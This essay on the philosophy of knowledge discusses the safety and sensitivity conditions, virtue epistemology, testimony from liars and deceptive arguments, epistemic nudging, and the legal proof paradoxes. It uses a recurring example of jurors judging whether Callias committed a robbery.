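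But the result now depends on which speech-writers were for hire. Suppose the only gifted speech-writer in Athens is the victim's brother, who would never have worked for Callias. The jurors could not easily have gone wrong about this robbery, yet they respond to the speech exactly as before. It is hard to believe that the speech-writer's love for his brother is what lets them know who did it. A defender of safety can reply that the jurors might easily have heard the same man accuse somebody innocent in another trial. That reply helps only if such trials are common and similar enough to count.

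Sensitivity gives the same answer whoever was for hire. The jurors don't know, because they would still have believed the brother if he had accused an innocent Callias. Legal theorists have used both conditions, and *Safety* (McBride 2017) discusses a proposal to apply safety to jury verdicts.

### Knowledge that was nearly a mistake

Some critics argue that people can know things they could easily have been wrong about. In an example from Juan Comesaña, Andy is giving a Halloween party and doesn't want Michael to come. Judy directs guests to the house down the left-hand road. If Michael appears, she is to tell him the same thing and then phone Andy, who will move the party to another house. Juan nearly came disguised as Michael but changed his mind. Judy gives him the usual directions, and he seems to know where the party is. If he had worn the disguise, Judy would have given him the same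 directions, but Andy would have moved the party and Juan's belief would have been false.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a man drinking a glass of pure water. The woman next to him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have spitefully put a tasteless poison in his glass. He seems to know that his water is pure, although he could easily have believed the same thing while drinking poison.

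Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, argues that these examples show only that the person was in danger of error shortly before forming the belief. A traveller who nearly boarded a plane that later crashed is not in danger while he sits at home. Likewise, once Juan has arrived without the disguise, the risk that Judy would mislead him has passed.

Bogardus then offers a counterexample in which the danger is still present. An extremely accurate clock is running perfectly, but a radioactive isotope beside it may decay at any moment and stop it. A man who reads the clock while it is still running seems to know the time, although the clock could easily have stopped just before he looked.

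Most replies again appeal to methods. Williamson counts drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water as different bases for belief, even though the drinker can't tell them apart, so what would have happened with the poisoned glass doesn't matter. But Henry's belief is unsafe only if looking at a barn and looking at a facade count as the same basis, and it is unclear why they should if the two drinks don't. In *Is Safety in Danger?*, Broncano-Berrocal recognises this difficulty and finds that several ways of distinguishing methods would stop safety from explaining well-known cases. He proposes his own principle, which takes account of facts outside the believer's mind.

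Another defence concerns only Comesaña's Halloween party example. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues that the example does not refute a more complicated condition that Sosa adopted in 2002, though that condition is not enough for knowledge either.

### Sums and spelling

Truths of mathematics raise a different problem, because they could not have been false. Sensitivity doesn't help us assess beliefs in them, since 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible world. On Sosa's version of safety, every belief in such a truth is automatically safe. But suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and ends up believing the first. Her belief is true, but it isn't knowledge.

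Pritchard and Williamson reply that she could easily have formed a different belief, a false one, by the same method, since the coin might have picked the second sum. Their reply also fits Plato's pupil, who spells "Theaetetus" correctly but gets the same first syllable wrong in "Theodorus". If he had memorised the name "Theaetetus", he could not have been wrong about how it begins, but he goes wrong about a very similar question. Whether his belief is unsafe depends on whether he answers both questions by the same method.

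### From luck to risk

Pritchard first defended safety through an account of luck. In his 2005 book, a lucky event is one that happens in the actual world but not in many of the closest worlds that start from the same conditions. If a sniper's bullet misses one man by a centimetre and another by a metre, the first is luckier, because the world in which he dies is closer.

Since about 2016 Pritchard has preferred to speak of *risk*, which concerns unwanted events that might happen, rather than luck, which concerns events that did. He measures both by how easily the event could come about, not by its probability. Suppose one bomb will go off only if certain numbers come up in a lottery, and another only if a series of bizarre and unrelated events takes place. Even if the odds are the same, Pritchard thinks the first bomb poses the greater risk, because so little would have to change for it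 to explode.

The change makes little difference to which beliefs count as safe, but it describes some cases better. It sounds more natural to say that Henry ran a high risk of being wrong about a barn in plain view than that he was lucky to be right. The change also gives a reason to care about safety, since people want to avoid methods that might easily mislead them. This reason is strongest before a person forms a belief. Once Henry has a true belief, the swamping objection applies to safety as much as to reliability.

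### Where the debate stands

According to Alspector-Kelly, safety is now by far the most popular alternative to sensitivity, largely because it seems to preserve closure, but he argues that it doesn't always. Suppose you are watching your car on a security monitor. You believe that it is in its parking space, and infer that nobody has stolen it. The monitor could easily have failed. You would then have phoned a friend, who would have told you that the car was still there while driving off in it. Your belief that the car is in its space is safe, because you formed it by watching a working monitor. But you could easily have made the same inference from your friend's lie, so your belief that nobody has stolen the car is unsafe.

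Williamson answers by counting the monitor as part of the basis for the second belief too. Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examined this way of extending methods in 2024, and philosophers still disagree about whether it works. A related problem is that small risks add up over a long chain of reasoning. Philosophers were still arguing in 2025 about whether these risks can destroy a person's knowledge of the conclusion.

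Few defenders of safety now think that a safe true belief is always knowledge. If his aunt was certain to send a letter, the boy who trusted his horoscope had a safe belief that one would come, but he didn't know that it would. Pritchard's character Temp, who relies on a broken thermometer that a hidden helper keeps accurate, is in much the same position. Both Sosa and Pritchard have since added a requirement that the believer's own abilities play a part in her being right.

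## Must the success be the believer's own?

The success must be at least partly the believer's own. Many philosophers now hold that a person knows something only if she is right because of her own intellectual abilities. This approach, called *virtue epistemology*, explains why neither Gettier's Smith nor the orator's jurors have knowledge. Its main difficulty is ordinary testimony, where a person is often right mainly because of somebody else's abilities.

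### The archer's shot

Sosa, who started the modern movement in the early 1980s, compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains his terms, a shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose one gust blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and another blows it back. Her shot was skillful and hit the target, but it did not hit the target because of her skill.

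In the same way, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from an intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because it comes from that competence. Sosa holds that the most basic kind of knowledge is apt belief. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* (1991), he describes a competence as something that would mostly lead a person to the truth about some range of matters under given conditions. Eyesight, for instance, is a competence to tell the shapes and colours of middle-sized objects in daylight at arm's length.

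This resembles reliabilism, but Sosa treats a belief as a performance, whereas Goldman treats it as the product of a process. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Virtue Epistemology* explains how this helps with the swamping objection. Unlike an espresso, a performance can be better because of how it came about, as a skilled archer's bullseye is a better shot than a beginner's lucky one. Sosa recognises the limits of this comparison in *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology*, where he says that an assassin's shots could be excellent as archery and still be moral abominations. So the comparison shows at most that knowing is a better *performance* than being right by luck, not that it does anybody more good.

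### Abilities and motives

Greco and Zagzebski agree with Sosa that a knower is right because of her intellectual virtues, but Greco explains "because" differently, and Zagzebski has a different idea of what a virtue is.

Greco thinks that when we say a person knows something, we give her credit for being right. In his work up to 2010, she deserves the credit if her reliable abilities are the most *salient* part of the explanation of why she has a true belief. What is salient depends on our interests and on what is unusual. If a tiger wanders into an apartment building and the residents panic, we say the tiger caused the panic, even though they wouldn't have panicked if they weren't afraid of tigers. Sosa requires only that the success *manifest* the person's competence, much as a glass manifests its fragility by breaking when dropped, even if the competence doesn't stand out from the other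 causes.

For Sosa and Greco, the virtues include faculties such as eyesight and memory. Zagzebski means character traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her definition of knowledge as true belief "arising out of acts of intellectual virtue". Motives matter on her view, though one of her defenders, Nathan King, says a knower need not already have the virtue, as long as she inquires from the kind of motive a virtuous person would have.

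An account based on character suits a juror who wants the truth and makes himself listen to the side he dislikes. It suits simple perception much less well, because a man woken by thunder knows that it thundered whatever his motives are. Faculties such as hearing therefore seem indispensable, although courage or perseverance may explain how a detective learned what others missed. Philosophers who start from character also disagree with one another. In *Should We Take Virtuous Acts as Evaluatively and Conceptually Primary?*, Matthews (2025) criticises Müller's proposal to start from virtuous acts instead of traits.

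### Gettier's cases and the orator's jury

Sosa distinguishes between explaining why somebody holds a belief and explaining why the belief is correct. Smith's reasoning about Nogot explains why he believes somebody in the office owns a Ford, but not why he is right, since it is Havit who owns one. Likewise, Mary's eyesight explains why she believes her husband is in the living room, but not why she is right, so neither belief is apt. Greco reaches the same verdict by arguing that something abnormal in such cases displaces the person's ability as the salient explanation. Critics complain that neither philosopher says enough about what it means for a belief to be correct "because of" the believer's ability.

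The jurors believe that Callias is guilty because the orator is skilled. They are right because he happened to be speaking for the side that was telling the truth, so they deserve no credit for being right. Nawar attributes much the same thought to Plato. The jurors did use some abilities, as Longworth objected, but those abilities would have led them to believe a false accusation just as readily.

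Virtue epistemology therefore explains why a juror lacks knowledge both when he is persuaded for a bad reason and when he has a good reason but is right by luck. Its implications are less clear for a juror who believes an honest neighbour. He is right mainly because *she* saw Callias take the money.

### A stranger in Chicago

Lackey (2008) presses this difficulty in *Knowledge and credit* with an example she first published a year earlier. Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who happens to be a lifelong resident. She tells him the tower is two blocks east, and he believes her without hesitation. Lackey thinks that Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but that the credit belongs to the passer-by.

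She compares Morris with Fiona, a driver in the same position as Henry among the barn facades. Fiona's eyesight contributes far more to her true belief than Morris's ability to pick out a sober adult does to his. Yet defenders of credit usually say that Morris deserves credit for his true belief and Fiona doesn't. Morris's surroundings are more favorable, but that has nothing to do with his efforts or abilities.

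Lackey concludes that credit theories face a dilemma:

- If credit is demanding enough to exclude Gettier cases, it also excludes Morris and a great deal of other ordinary testimony.
- If credit is easy enough for Morris to earn, people in Gettier cases earn it too.

Wayne Riggs denies that Morris knows, calling it terrible practice to pick a stranger at random and believe whatever they say. Lackey replies that Morris is not that gullible, since he would not have believed a drunk, or anybody who told him that the tower was in France. A theory that requires more than this for knowledge rules out too much, because it implies that an air passenger doesn't know the name of the woman in the next seat after she has introduced herself, and that a pupil new to history can't learn a date from his teacher.

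Greco answers that Morris knows only if he is a reliable judge of whom to believe, in which case he deserves credit. Lackey objects that if this only requires being able to tell adults from toddlers, it does not explain why Morris is right about where the tower is. Being able to tell honest, well-informed strangers from plausible liars would explain more, but hardly anybody has that ability.

In *Two problems of easy credit* (2009), Riggs also distinguishes between deserving praise for something and its being attributable to you. A man who walks to the corner shop deserves no praise, but the walk is still his own doing. The distinction is a fair reply to the objection that Morris did nothing impressive, but it doesn't explain why his being right is attributable to him when it depended so heavily on what the passer-by knew.

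### Can the credit be shared?

Sosa thinks partial credit is enough for knowledge. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass deserves some of the credit, although the touchdown also depends on the rest of the team. Morris similarly contributes a small part to a success due mostly to a wider social competence. Sosa says Smith doesn't get even partial credit, because his reasoning in no way explains why he is right. Sosa accepts that people like Fiona have knowledge of the basic kind.

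Lackey replies with the case of Nolan, who looks into a field and believes that there are two sheep in it. He sees one sheep and a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween, but a second sheep is standing out of sight behind a rock. Nolan deserves partial credit, since he saw one of the sheep, but he doesn't know that there are two.

Sosa's defenders might say that Nolan deserves all the credit for part of the truth, whereas Morris deserves part of the credit for the whole truth. To meet this reply, Lackey adds a case in which Isabella spends three days on a mathematical proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from it after the first day and adds one elsewhere after the second. The changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her ability surely earns her part of the credit for the whole truth, but she is right by luck.

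This shows that partial credit can't be sufficient for knowledge. Sosa has since put more weight on whether the match between belief and truth is merely a coincidence. That separates the two cases, since Isabella's conclusion is true by coincidence, while the passer-by tells Morris that the tower is two blocks east because it is. But coincidence, rather than credit, is then what distinguishes knowledge from other true beliefs, which takes us back to Unger's "not at all accidental".

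Pritchard (2009), in *Apt performance and epistemic value*, doubts that small contributions earn credit. He imagines an expert archer who stands behind a novice, steadies her arms and guides her aim. The arrow hits the target, but we would not call the hit the novice's achievement. Carter, in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, defends Sosa by arguing that we needn't compare contributions. If Morris is a reliable judge of testimony, his being right can manifest his competence even if the passer-by contributed more. But the novice must also have done something, such as releasing the string, so Carter needs to explain why Morris's part is different in kind from hers.

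Perhaps we should give up the idea that the achievement has to be the hearer's. Greco (2020), in *Joint Agency and the Role of Trust in Testimonial Knowledge*, now holds that speaker and hearer pass on knowledge by acting together in a relationship of trust. This fits an honest witness and an attentive juror, and it excludes an orator who wants a conviction whether or not the jurors learn the truth. Ólafsson (2023), in *Unwanted knowledge transmission*, objects that people can pass on knowledge without this kind of cooperation. For example, a juror who covers his ears to avoid hearing about the case outside court might still learn who took the money if a neighbour shouts it at him anyway.

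### The helper at the thermostat

Pritchard instead thinks that credit theorists go wrong by using one condition both to exclude luck and to connect the belief with the believer's abilities.

He argues that aptness does not exclude all harmful luck. Suppose an archer picks one target at random from a row and hits it. Unknown to her, invisible force fields protect all the others. She could easily have failed, but her shot is as much an achievement as it would have been on an ordinary range. By the same reasoning, Henry's belief that he is looking at a barn is apt, although it is not safe. Sosa concludes that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, while Pritchard concludes that apt belief isn't always knowledge. Greco avoids the choice by saying that Henry has no ability to recognise barns *in that district*. That is hard to accept, since we don't think a pianist loses her ability to play when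 she performs in a hall that nearly flooded.

Safety isn't enough either, as Pritchard's example of Temp shows. Temp checks his room's temperature on a thermometer he has no reason to distrust. The thermometer is broken and its reading changes at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper who controls the heating makes the room match the reading. Temp's belief therefore could not easily be false. A thermometer is normally useful because its reading depends on the temperature. Here that dependence is reversed, so Temp's ability to read a thermometer doesn't explain why he is right.

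Pritchard therefore proposes that a person knows something if and only if her true belief is safe and her being right is, to a significant degree, due to her cognitive ability. Because the safety condition rules out Gettier cases, the ability condition can be weak enough for Morris to meet, which lets Pritchard escape Lackey's dilemma.

| Case | Is the belief safe? | Does the believer's ability contribute significantly? | Knowledge, on Pritchard's view? |
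|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and her brother-in-law | No | No | No |
| Henry among the facades | No | Yes | No |
| Temp | Yes | No | No |
| Morris | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the double condition, the jurors whose only available speech-writer was the victim's brother also lack knowledge, because their own abilities contributed little to their being right.

Carter objects that Pritchard can no longer explain why knowledge is valuable, because a success to which a person merely contributes need not be her achievement. Pritchard concedes that his account is messier than Sosa's and has no equally simple explanation of that value. His account also faces the counterexamples to safety, such as the case of a man who reads a working clock that could stop at any moment.

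A change to Lackey's sheep case suggests a deeper problem. Suppose that whenever the farmer dresses up the goat, he ties a real sheep behind the rock. Nolan's belief that there are two sheep in the field is now safe, and his eyesight contributes about as much as before. He still doesn't seem to know that there are two, because what makes his belief safe has nothing to do with what he sees. Pritchard could reply that seeing one sheep is not a significant enough contribution, but he would then have to explain why Morris's contribution is. It seems that the believer's ability must help explain why she could not easily have been wrong, and two separate conditions do not guarantee that.

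### Sosa's later work

Sosa has responded to cases like Henry's by recognising several grades of knowledge. In 2007 he distinguished *animal* knowledge, which is apt belief, from *reflective* knowledge, which also requires an apt belief that one's belief is apt. Greco's *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of Sosa's 2021 book of the same name, describes how the scheme has grown. A quiz contestant who guesses is only trying to be right, but a cancer specialist who makes a diagnosis is trying to be right *through competence*, like a hunter who chooses her shots well and also shoots well. When competence of this higher kind guides a successful judgement, Sosa calls the result "knowing full well". A juror with such knowledge would weigh the evidence properly, and would have withheld judgement if there had been too little of it.

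Sosa has added a further grade, *secure* knowledge. In his example, Simone is a pilot whose trainers often put her in a flight simulator that she can't tell from a real plane. Today she is flying a real plane. Sosa holds that she can know full well what she is doing, but not securely, because she could easily have been in the simulator. This distinction may explain why people disagree about Henry, if some are asking whether he knows and others whether his knowledge is secure. It also makes it harder to say what ordinary speakers mean by "know".

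The 2021 book also gives a role to *default assumptions*, which a knower must make but need not know to be true. A baseball player deserves full credit for a catch under floodlights even if, unknown to her, the lights were about to fail. She may assume they will stay on unless something suggests otherwise. Michael Williams (2025), in *Skepticism and Virtue Epistemology*, calls Sosa's new position a striking turn, since Sosa now argues that competence alone cannot answer the sceptic. Greco doubts that it adds much, because virtue epistemologists had always allowed people to leave such things unchecked, and he doesn't see what Sosa gains by requiring the assumptions.

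The idea does suggest a difference between Morris and Plato's jurors. Morris has no reason to suspect the passer-by, so he can reasonably take her honesty for granted. The jurors can't do the same with a litigant, because his opponent contradicts him.

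## Can a deceptive argument give knowledge?

A deceptive argument can give knowledge if what the hearer relies on still depends on the facts. Most deception breaks that dependence, which is why people rarely learn anything from liars. But some deceivers leave it intact, and it can be missing even when the speaker is honest. Whether the man who persuaded a juror was honest therefore does not determine whether the juror knows that Callias took the money.

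### Persuasion without teaching

Suppose a prosecutor wrongly believes that Callias is innocent and invents evidence against him. The jurors he persuades have a true belief but not knowledge. Their belief is insensitive, because if Callias had been innocent, the prosecutor would have told the same story and they would still have believed it. Their belief also rests on a false step.

A speaker who does not lie can also leave jurors without knowledge. In *On Bullshit*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar from the speaker who is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to keep track of what he takes to be true in order to lead people away from it. The indifferent speaker says whatever suits his purpose, true or false. A hired orator who never asks whether his client is in the right is indifferent in this way, and a juror who relies on him lacks knowledge because the juror's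 belief is insensitive too. But a speaker's indifference does no harm when something else makes his words depend on the facts. A bored clerk who reads out an honest witness's statement may not care whether it is true, but the jurors can learn as much from him as they would from the witness.

A speaker who knows the truth may also argue for it badly. A neighbour saw Callias take the money but doubts that the jurors will believe her, so she argues that he must be the thief because he is left-handed. A juror who is convinced by this argument doesn't know that Callias is the thief, because it would count just as much against any other left-handed man. Another juror thinks the argument is silly, but he believes her because he can tell that she is honest and well placed to know. He may well know that Callias is the thief, because his belief is based on her word and not on her argument.

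True evidence can mislead if somebody has selected it. Suppose a prosecutor collects 20 facts about Callias's habits and movements. For an innocent man, each has a one in five chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others. Four of them look suspicious, and the prosecutor reads out only those. A juror who assumes that nobody checked anything else will think an innocent man would look this bad only once in 625 times (1/5 to the fourth power). In fact, an innocent man would supply at least four suspicious facts about 59% of the time. Everything the juror has heard about Callias is true, but he doesn't know that Callias is guilty, because the prosecutor could easily have made an equally impressive case against an innocent man. Selection matters less when the evidence is very strong. If three honest neighbours watched Callias empty the chest, the jurors can know that he did it even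 though the prosecutor has left out Callias's gifts to the poor.

Finally, a juror may accept an honest speaker's sound argument only because of her beautiful voice. His belief isn't based on the argument, so he doesn't have knowledge either.

### Can a speaker give what she doesn't have?

Many philosophers hold that testimony only passes on knowledge the speaker already has. Robert Audi, quoted in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*, writes: "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p". On this view, a liar can't give anyone knowledge by testimony, because he doesn't believe what he says and so doesn't know it.

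The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides the view into two claims:

- *Necessity*: a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.
- *Sufficiency*: if the speaker knows it, and the hearer believes it on the basis of her testimony and has no undefeated reason for doubt, then the hearer knows it too.

The view that a speaker must have knowledge to pass it on is attractive when we compare testimony with memory, since people can't remember today what they never knew before.

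Lackey, whose dilemma about credit also involved testimony, rejects both claims. She argues against sufficiency with the case of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it, but he would have done so even with massive evidence that Kevin was joking, so he doesn't seem to know it. A juror captivated by an orator is in much the same position, even if the orator knows who took the money.

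Her best-known case against necessity is about Stella, a devout teacher who believes in creationism. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it and thinks she shouldn't impose her faith on her pupils. She prepares her lesson from reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to know that this is true, although she doesn't believe it herself.

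Faulkner (2009), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, replies that this shows only that necessity is badly worded. Stella passes on what biologists know, and it is enough that somebody in the chain of testimony knows. In *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, Lackey (1999) had already distinguished a weaker thesis of this kind, that at least the first speaker must know.

Carter and Nickel try to refute the weaker thesis too. They imagine three excellent physicists whose religion implies that a certain particle does not exist. One of them observes it and writes up the result, and the other two repeat the experiment and recommend publication. None of the three believes the result, and neither does Stella, who teaches it to her physics class. Her pupils seem to learn that the particle exists, although nobody before them knew it. Tyler Burge replies to such cases that the chain as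 a whole has the knowledge, even if no single person in it meets all the requirements for knowing. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic, since people can learn from an instrument that gives its readings in words, and nobody supposes that the instrument knows what it reports.

They also offer a courtroom example, adapted from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. In their version, Dmitri did kill his father, but his fiancée Katerina can't believe it. Under cross-examination, she agrees that the evidence suggests he is guilty, because she can see that the court will conclude this. A man walks in at that moment, hears her, and learns that the evidence suggests Dmitri's guilt. This example is less convincing than the one about the physicists, because Katerina seems to know what the evidence suggests by the court's standards and refuses only to believe that Dmitri did it.

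### The reliable liar

Stella misleads her pupils about what she believes, but she is trying to tell them the truth. Lackey's other well-known example is a habitual liar called Bertha. A brain lesion makes Bertha mistake each animal on a certain list for the next one. Surgery then alters the lesion so that whenever she decides to say something about an animal on the list, she says it about the one before. If the list begins with a deer and a horse, then when she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it is a deer. Her statements about these animals are always true, even though her beliefs about them are always false. Lackey thinks people can learn from Bertha what animals she has seen.

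Faulkner agrees that hearers can gain knowledge from Bertha's statements, but only by treating her as they would a thermometer. Someone who has found that her statements are reliable can infer from them what she saw. In his view, this isn't knowledge by testimony, because in the central cases of testimony speakers tell us what they believe, and Bertha doesn't.

This reply concedes that a lie can give knowledge. The remaining dispute is whether the hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. A hearer who treats Bertha's statements like thermometer readings plainly needs such evidence. Lackey thinks that hearers always need some positive reason to trust a speaker, and that the speaker's statement must also be reliable. She presents this combination as a compromise, but Faulkner thinks it amounts to the view that testimony is just another kind of evidence.

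Zimmerman (2008), in another review of *Learning from Words*, accepts the verdict about Stella but holds that speakers' beliefs still matter. If her pupils found out why she rejects evolution, some of them might come to reject it too, which suggests that they had been relying on the assumption that she believed what she taught. Zimmerman also points out that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber conscientious people like Stella, so a sensible listener who discovers that a speaker doesn't believe her own words will usually stop believing them. This is a good rule for jurors, even though Bertha and Stella are exceptions to it.

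### From the robbery to the jury

Longworth gives a more detailed account of what knowledge requires, distinguishing two kinds of ways of knowing. *Generative* ways, such as perceiving and grasping a truth by the intellect, let a person find something out for the first time. *Transmissive* ways, such as memory and being taught, only preserve or pass on a sensitivity to the facts that somebody gained generatively. Following a proof is partly generative and partly transmissive, since it starts from what a person already knows and leads to something new.

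For a juror to learn about the robbery from a witness, several things must go right:

1. The witness must see the robbery properly, with good enough light and enough attention.
2. She must keep what she learned in memory.
3. She must make it available to others, normally by telling them what she knows and no more than that.
4. The juror must hear and understand her, and accept what she says without being gullible.
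5. If anyone passes the report on between them, that person must both receive it and repeat it properly.

Longworth deliberately does not require everyone in the chain to *know* what they pass on. He mentions a mathematician who fails to know a theorem only because he has given up the methods that prove it, but who might still be able to put others in a position to know it. This allows the chain to include Stella, whose lesson is based on the evidence even though her beliefs aren't.

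An advocate may stand between the witness and the juror. If he repeats her report accurately because it is what she said, the chain holds, even if he cares only about his fee. It breaks if he embellishes her story, for example by saying that she saw Callias's face when she saw only his cloak. It also breaks if he would have accused Callias whatever she had told him, even if he saw the robbery himself. Such an advocate knows that Callias did it, but his accusation doesn't depend on that knowledge, so a juror who takes his word for it doesn't come to know it. A juror who ignores the advocate and believes the witness has a separate chain, which the advocate's dishonesty doesn't affect.

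The account locates the fault well in these cases but doesn't define what counts as working "properly". This matters for Bertha, whose statements are sensitive to what she sees only because two faults cancel out. A defender of the account could say that this isn't a proper way to pass anything on, or that after surgery it is an odd but perfectly good one. Neither answer follows from Longworth's conditions alone.

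### What can the juror do?

Philosophers disagree about whether hearers need any reason to trust a speaker. *Reductionists* hold that hearers need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves come from testimony. *Non-reductionists* hold that hearers are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. The dispute matters less in court, because each litigant's denials give the jurors a reason to doubt the other.

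Watching a speaker closely may not help a juror much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers conclude from work in social psychology that people are poor at telling when testimony is false, though others read the findings more favourably. A juror therefore does better to look for evidence that a liar can't easily control.

A deceptive argument can lead a hearer to knowledge if he checks its premises. Suppose a prosecutor falsely claims to have looked in the stolen chest and seen Callias's knife there. The jurors open the chest because of this lie, and the knife happens to be inside. They now know it is there because they can see it. In a passage of the *Republic* that Longworth quotes (518b–d), Socrates says that education does not put knowledge into the soul but turns the soul to look in the right direction, which a liar can also do by accident.

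The obvious remedy for selected evidence is to hear the other side. The defence can read out the 16 facts about Callias that don't look suspicious, and the jurors will see that the other four mean very little. This works only if the defence knows what the prosecutor left out and can present it.

Questioning works best when the jurors can compare the answers. Suppose they question two neighbours separately about three details of the robbery, such as which door Callias used, and each question has four equally likely answers. If both neighbours are inventing their answers independently, they will agree on all three only one time in 64. Honest neighbours with good memories will nearly always agree. Full agreement therefore makes the odds that they are honest rather than inventing almost 64 times higher. But if they rehearsed together, their agreement is very little evidence of honesty.

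So a juror can move from persuasion to knowledge, but only by making checks that would probably have turned out differently if Callias had been innocent, and basing his verdict on the results. Effort alone isn't enough, since a juror who asks a well-rehearsed liar ten searching questions has been diligent and still doesn't know. Longworth is right that care alone can't make up for a speaker who has no knowledge to pass on, but a careful juror may find evidence that means he no longer needs to rely on the speaker. Socrates could still insist that only an eyewitness knows who took the money, but he could no longer say that such a juror had merely been persuaded.

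### Nudging people towards the truth

Someone who knows the truth might also manipulate people into believing it. In behavioural economics, a *nudge* is a way of influencing people's choices without removing any options or changing their costs much. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is an example. Philosophers have recently asked whether nudging people towards true beliefs can give them knowledge.

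Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that well-designed nudges give people reasons, so nudging doesn't bypass reasoning. Making organ donation the default, for example, works as an implicit recommendation. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, objects that people often stick with a default only because changing it takes effort. Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p*, add that if defaults worked only as recommendations, they should be no more effective than recommendations. But opt-out schemes have increased donor enrolment more than official appeals have. Piedrahita and Vermaire accept that a nudge may provide some reason for a belief, but they count it as a nudge only if the strength of that reason doesn't explain its effect. When a beloved actor reads out a politician's advertisement, his taking part is slight evidence in her favour, but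 the campaign is counting on a much larger effect.

Grundmann thinks even a nudge that gives no reasons might produce knowledge. In his example, a court has convicted John, a charismatic politician, of murder on overwhelming evidence, but his loyal supporters won't believe he is guilty. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, presents the trial in a way that makes John seem suspicious and picks ugly photographs of him. This convinces one supporter, Mia, that he is guilty. Grundmann argues that Mia knows this if a safe true belief is always knowledge, and if her method of forming the belief includes Alicia's part in it. For a nudge to produce knowledge, the nudger must typically know the truth, want people to believe it, and be consistently good at getting them to.

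Grundmann acknowledges that both of his assumptions are disputed. His example has one advantage over Pritchard's story of Temp, in that Alicia makes Mia's belief fit the facts, whereas Temp's hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the thermometer. But Mia responds only to the photographs, and would have believed John guilty just as readily if someone less scrupulous had chosen them.

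Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock suggest that Mia could have a justified belief if the nudge also made her think that the evidence supported it. Piedrahita and Vermaire reply with the case of a juror who convicts a guilty man because the prosecutor has exploited her racism. Her prejudice also makes her think that the evidence proves his guilt, which it does. They deny that she knows he is guilty, even if prosecutors like this one appeal to racism only when the defendant is guilty. Their judgment seems right, and it also counts against Grundmann, because such prosecutors are as reliable as Alicia.

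Matheson and Joly Chock also suggest that the evidence might bring someone close to a belief, so that a nudge only has to supply the rest. Piedrahita and Vermaire allow that a bias can be harmless, but only when the evidence would have been enough without it. A man who is too quick to suspect theft still knows that somebody picked his pocket if he watches it happen on security footage.

Nudges can lead to knowledge more straightforwardly by removing a distraction, and Piedrahita and Vermaire call these *enabling* nudges. Suppose a juror has heard strong testimony against Callias, but the sight of Callias's weeping children keeps him from believing it. An official moves the children out of view, and the juror then believes the testimony because it is strong. He was lucky that the official stepped in, but this luck no more undermines his knowledge than it does that of a bystander who happens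 to be looking when a robber's mask slips.

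## Should courts require knowledge of guilt?

Courts probably shouldn't require knowledge of guilt, although a verdict that amounts to knowledge is better than one that merely happens to be correct. Nobody can know something false, so if jurors were allowed to convict only when they knew the defendant was guilty, even careful jurors would break the rule by convicting an innocent man. But probable guilt doesn't seem to be enough either. Courts often refuse to rely on statistics that make a claim very likely, yet they accept eyewitness testimony that is more likely to be wrong. Philosophers call these cases the *proof paradoxes*.

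### The rodeo, the prison yard and the bus

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined that 1,000 people are watching a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can show whether any particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. They sue one man for the price of admission. A claimant in a civil case normally has to prove the claim by a *preponderance of the evidence*, which textbooks explain as showing that it is more likely true than false. The probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%, so by that standard he should lose. By the same reasoning, everybody else in the stands should lose too, and the organisers would collect 1,000 fees while admitting that 499 people had already paid.

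Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a higher threshold does not remove the difficulty. In Charles Nesson's example from 1979, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides in a shed. A distant witness sees this but can't tell the prisoners apart. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one on that basis. If 96% seems too low, the example can be changed to 1,000 prisoners with one hiding, which makes each 99.9% likely to be guilty.

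The third case is a real lawsuit that Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018). In February 1941 Betty Smith was driving in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She did not get a clear look at the bus, and there were no other witnesses. Rapid Transit ran the only bus line on that street, so the bus was probably its own, though it could have been private or chartered. She sued the company and lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1945. Justice Spalding allowed that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favour her claim, but said that this "was not enough."

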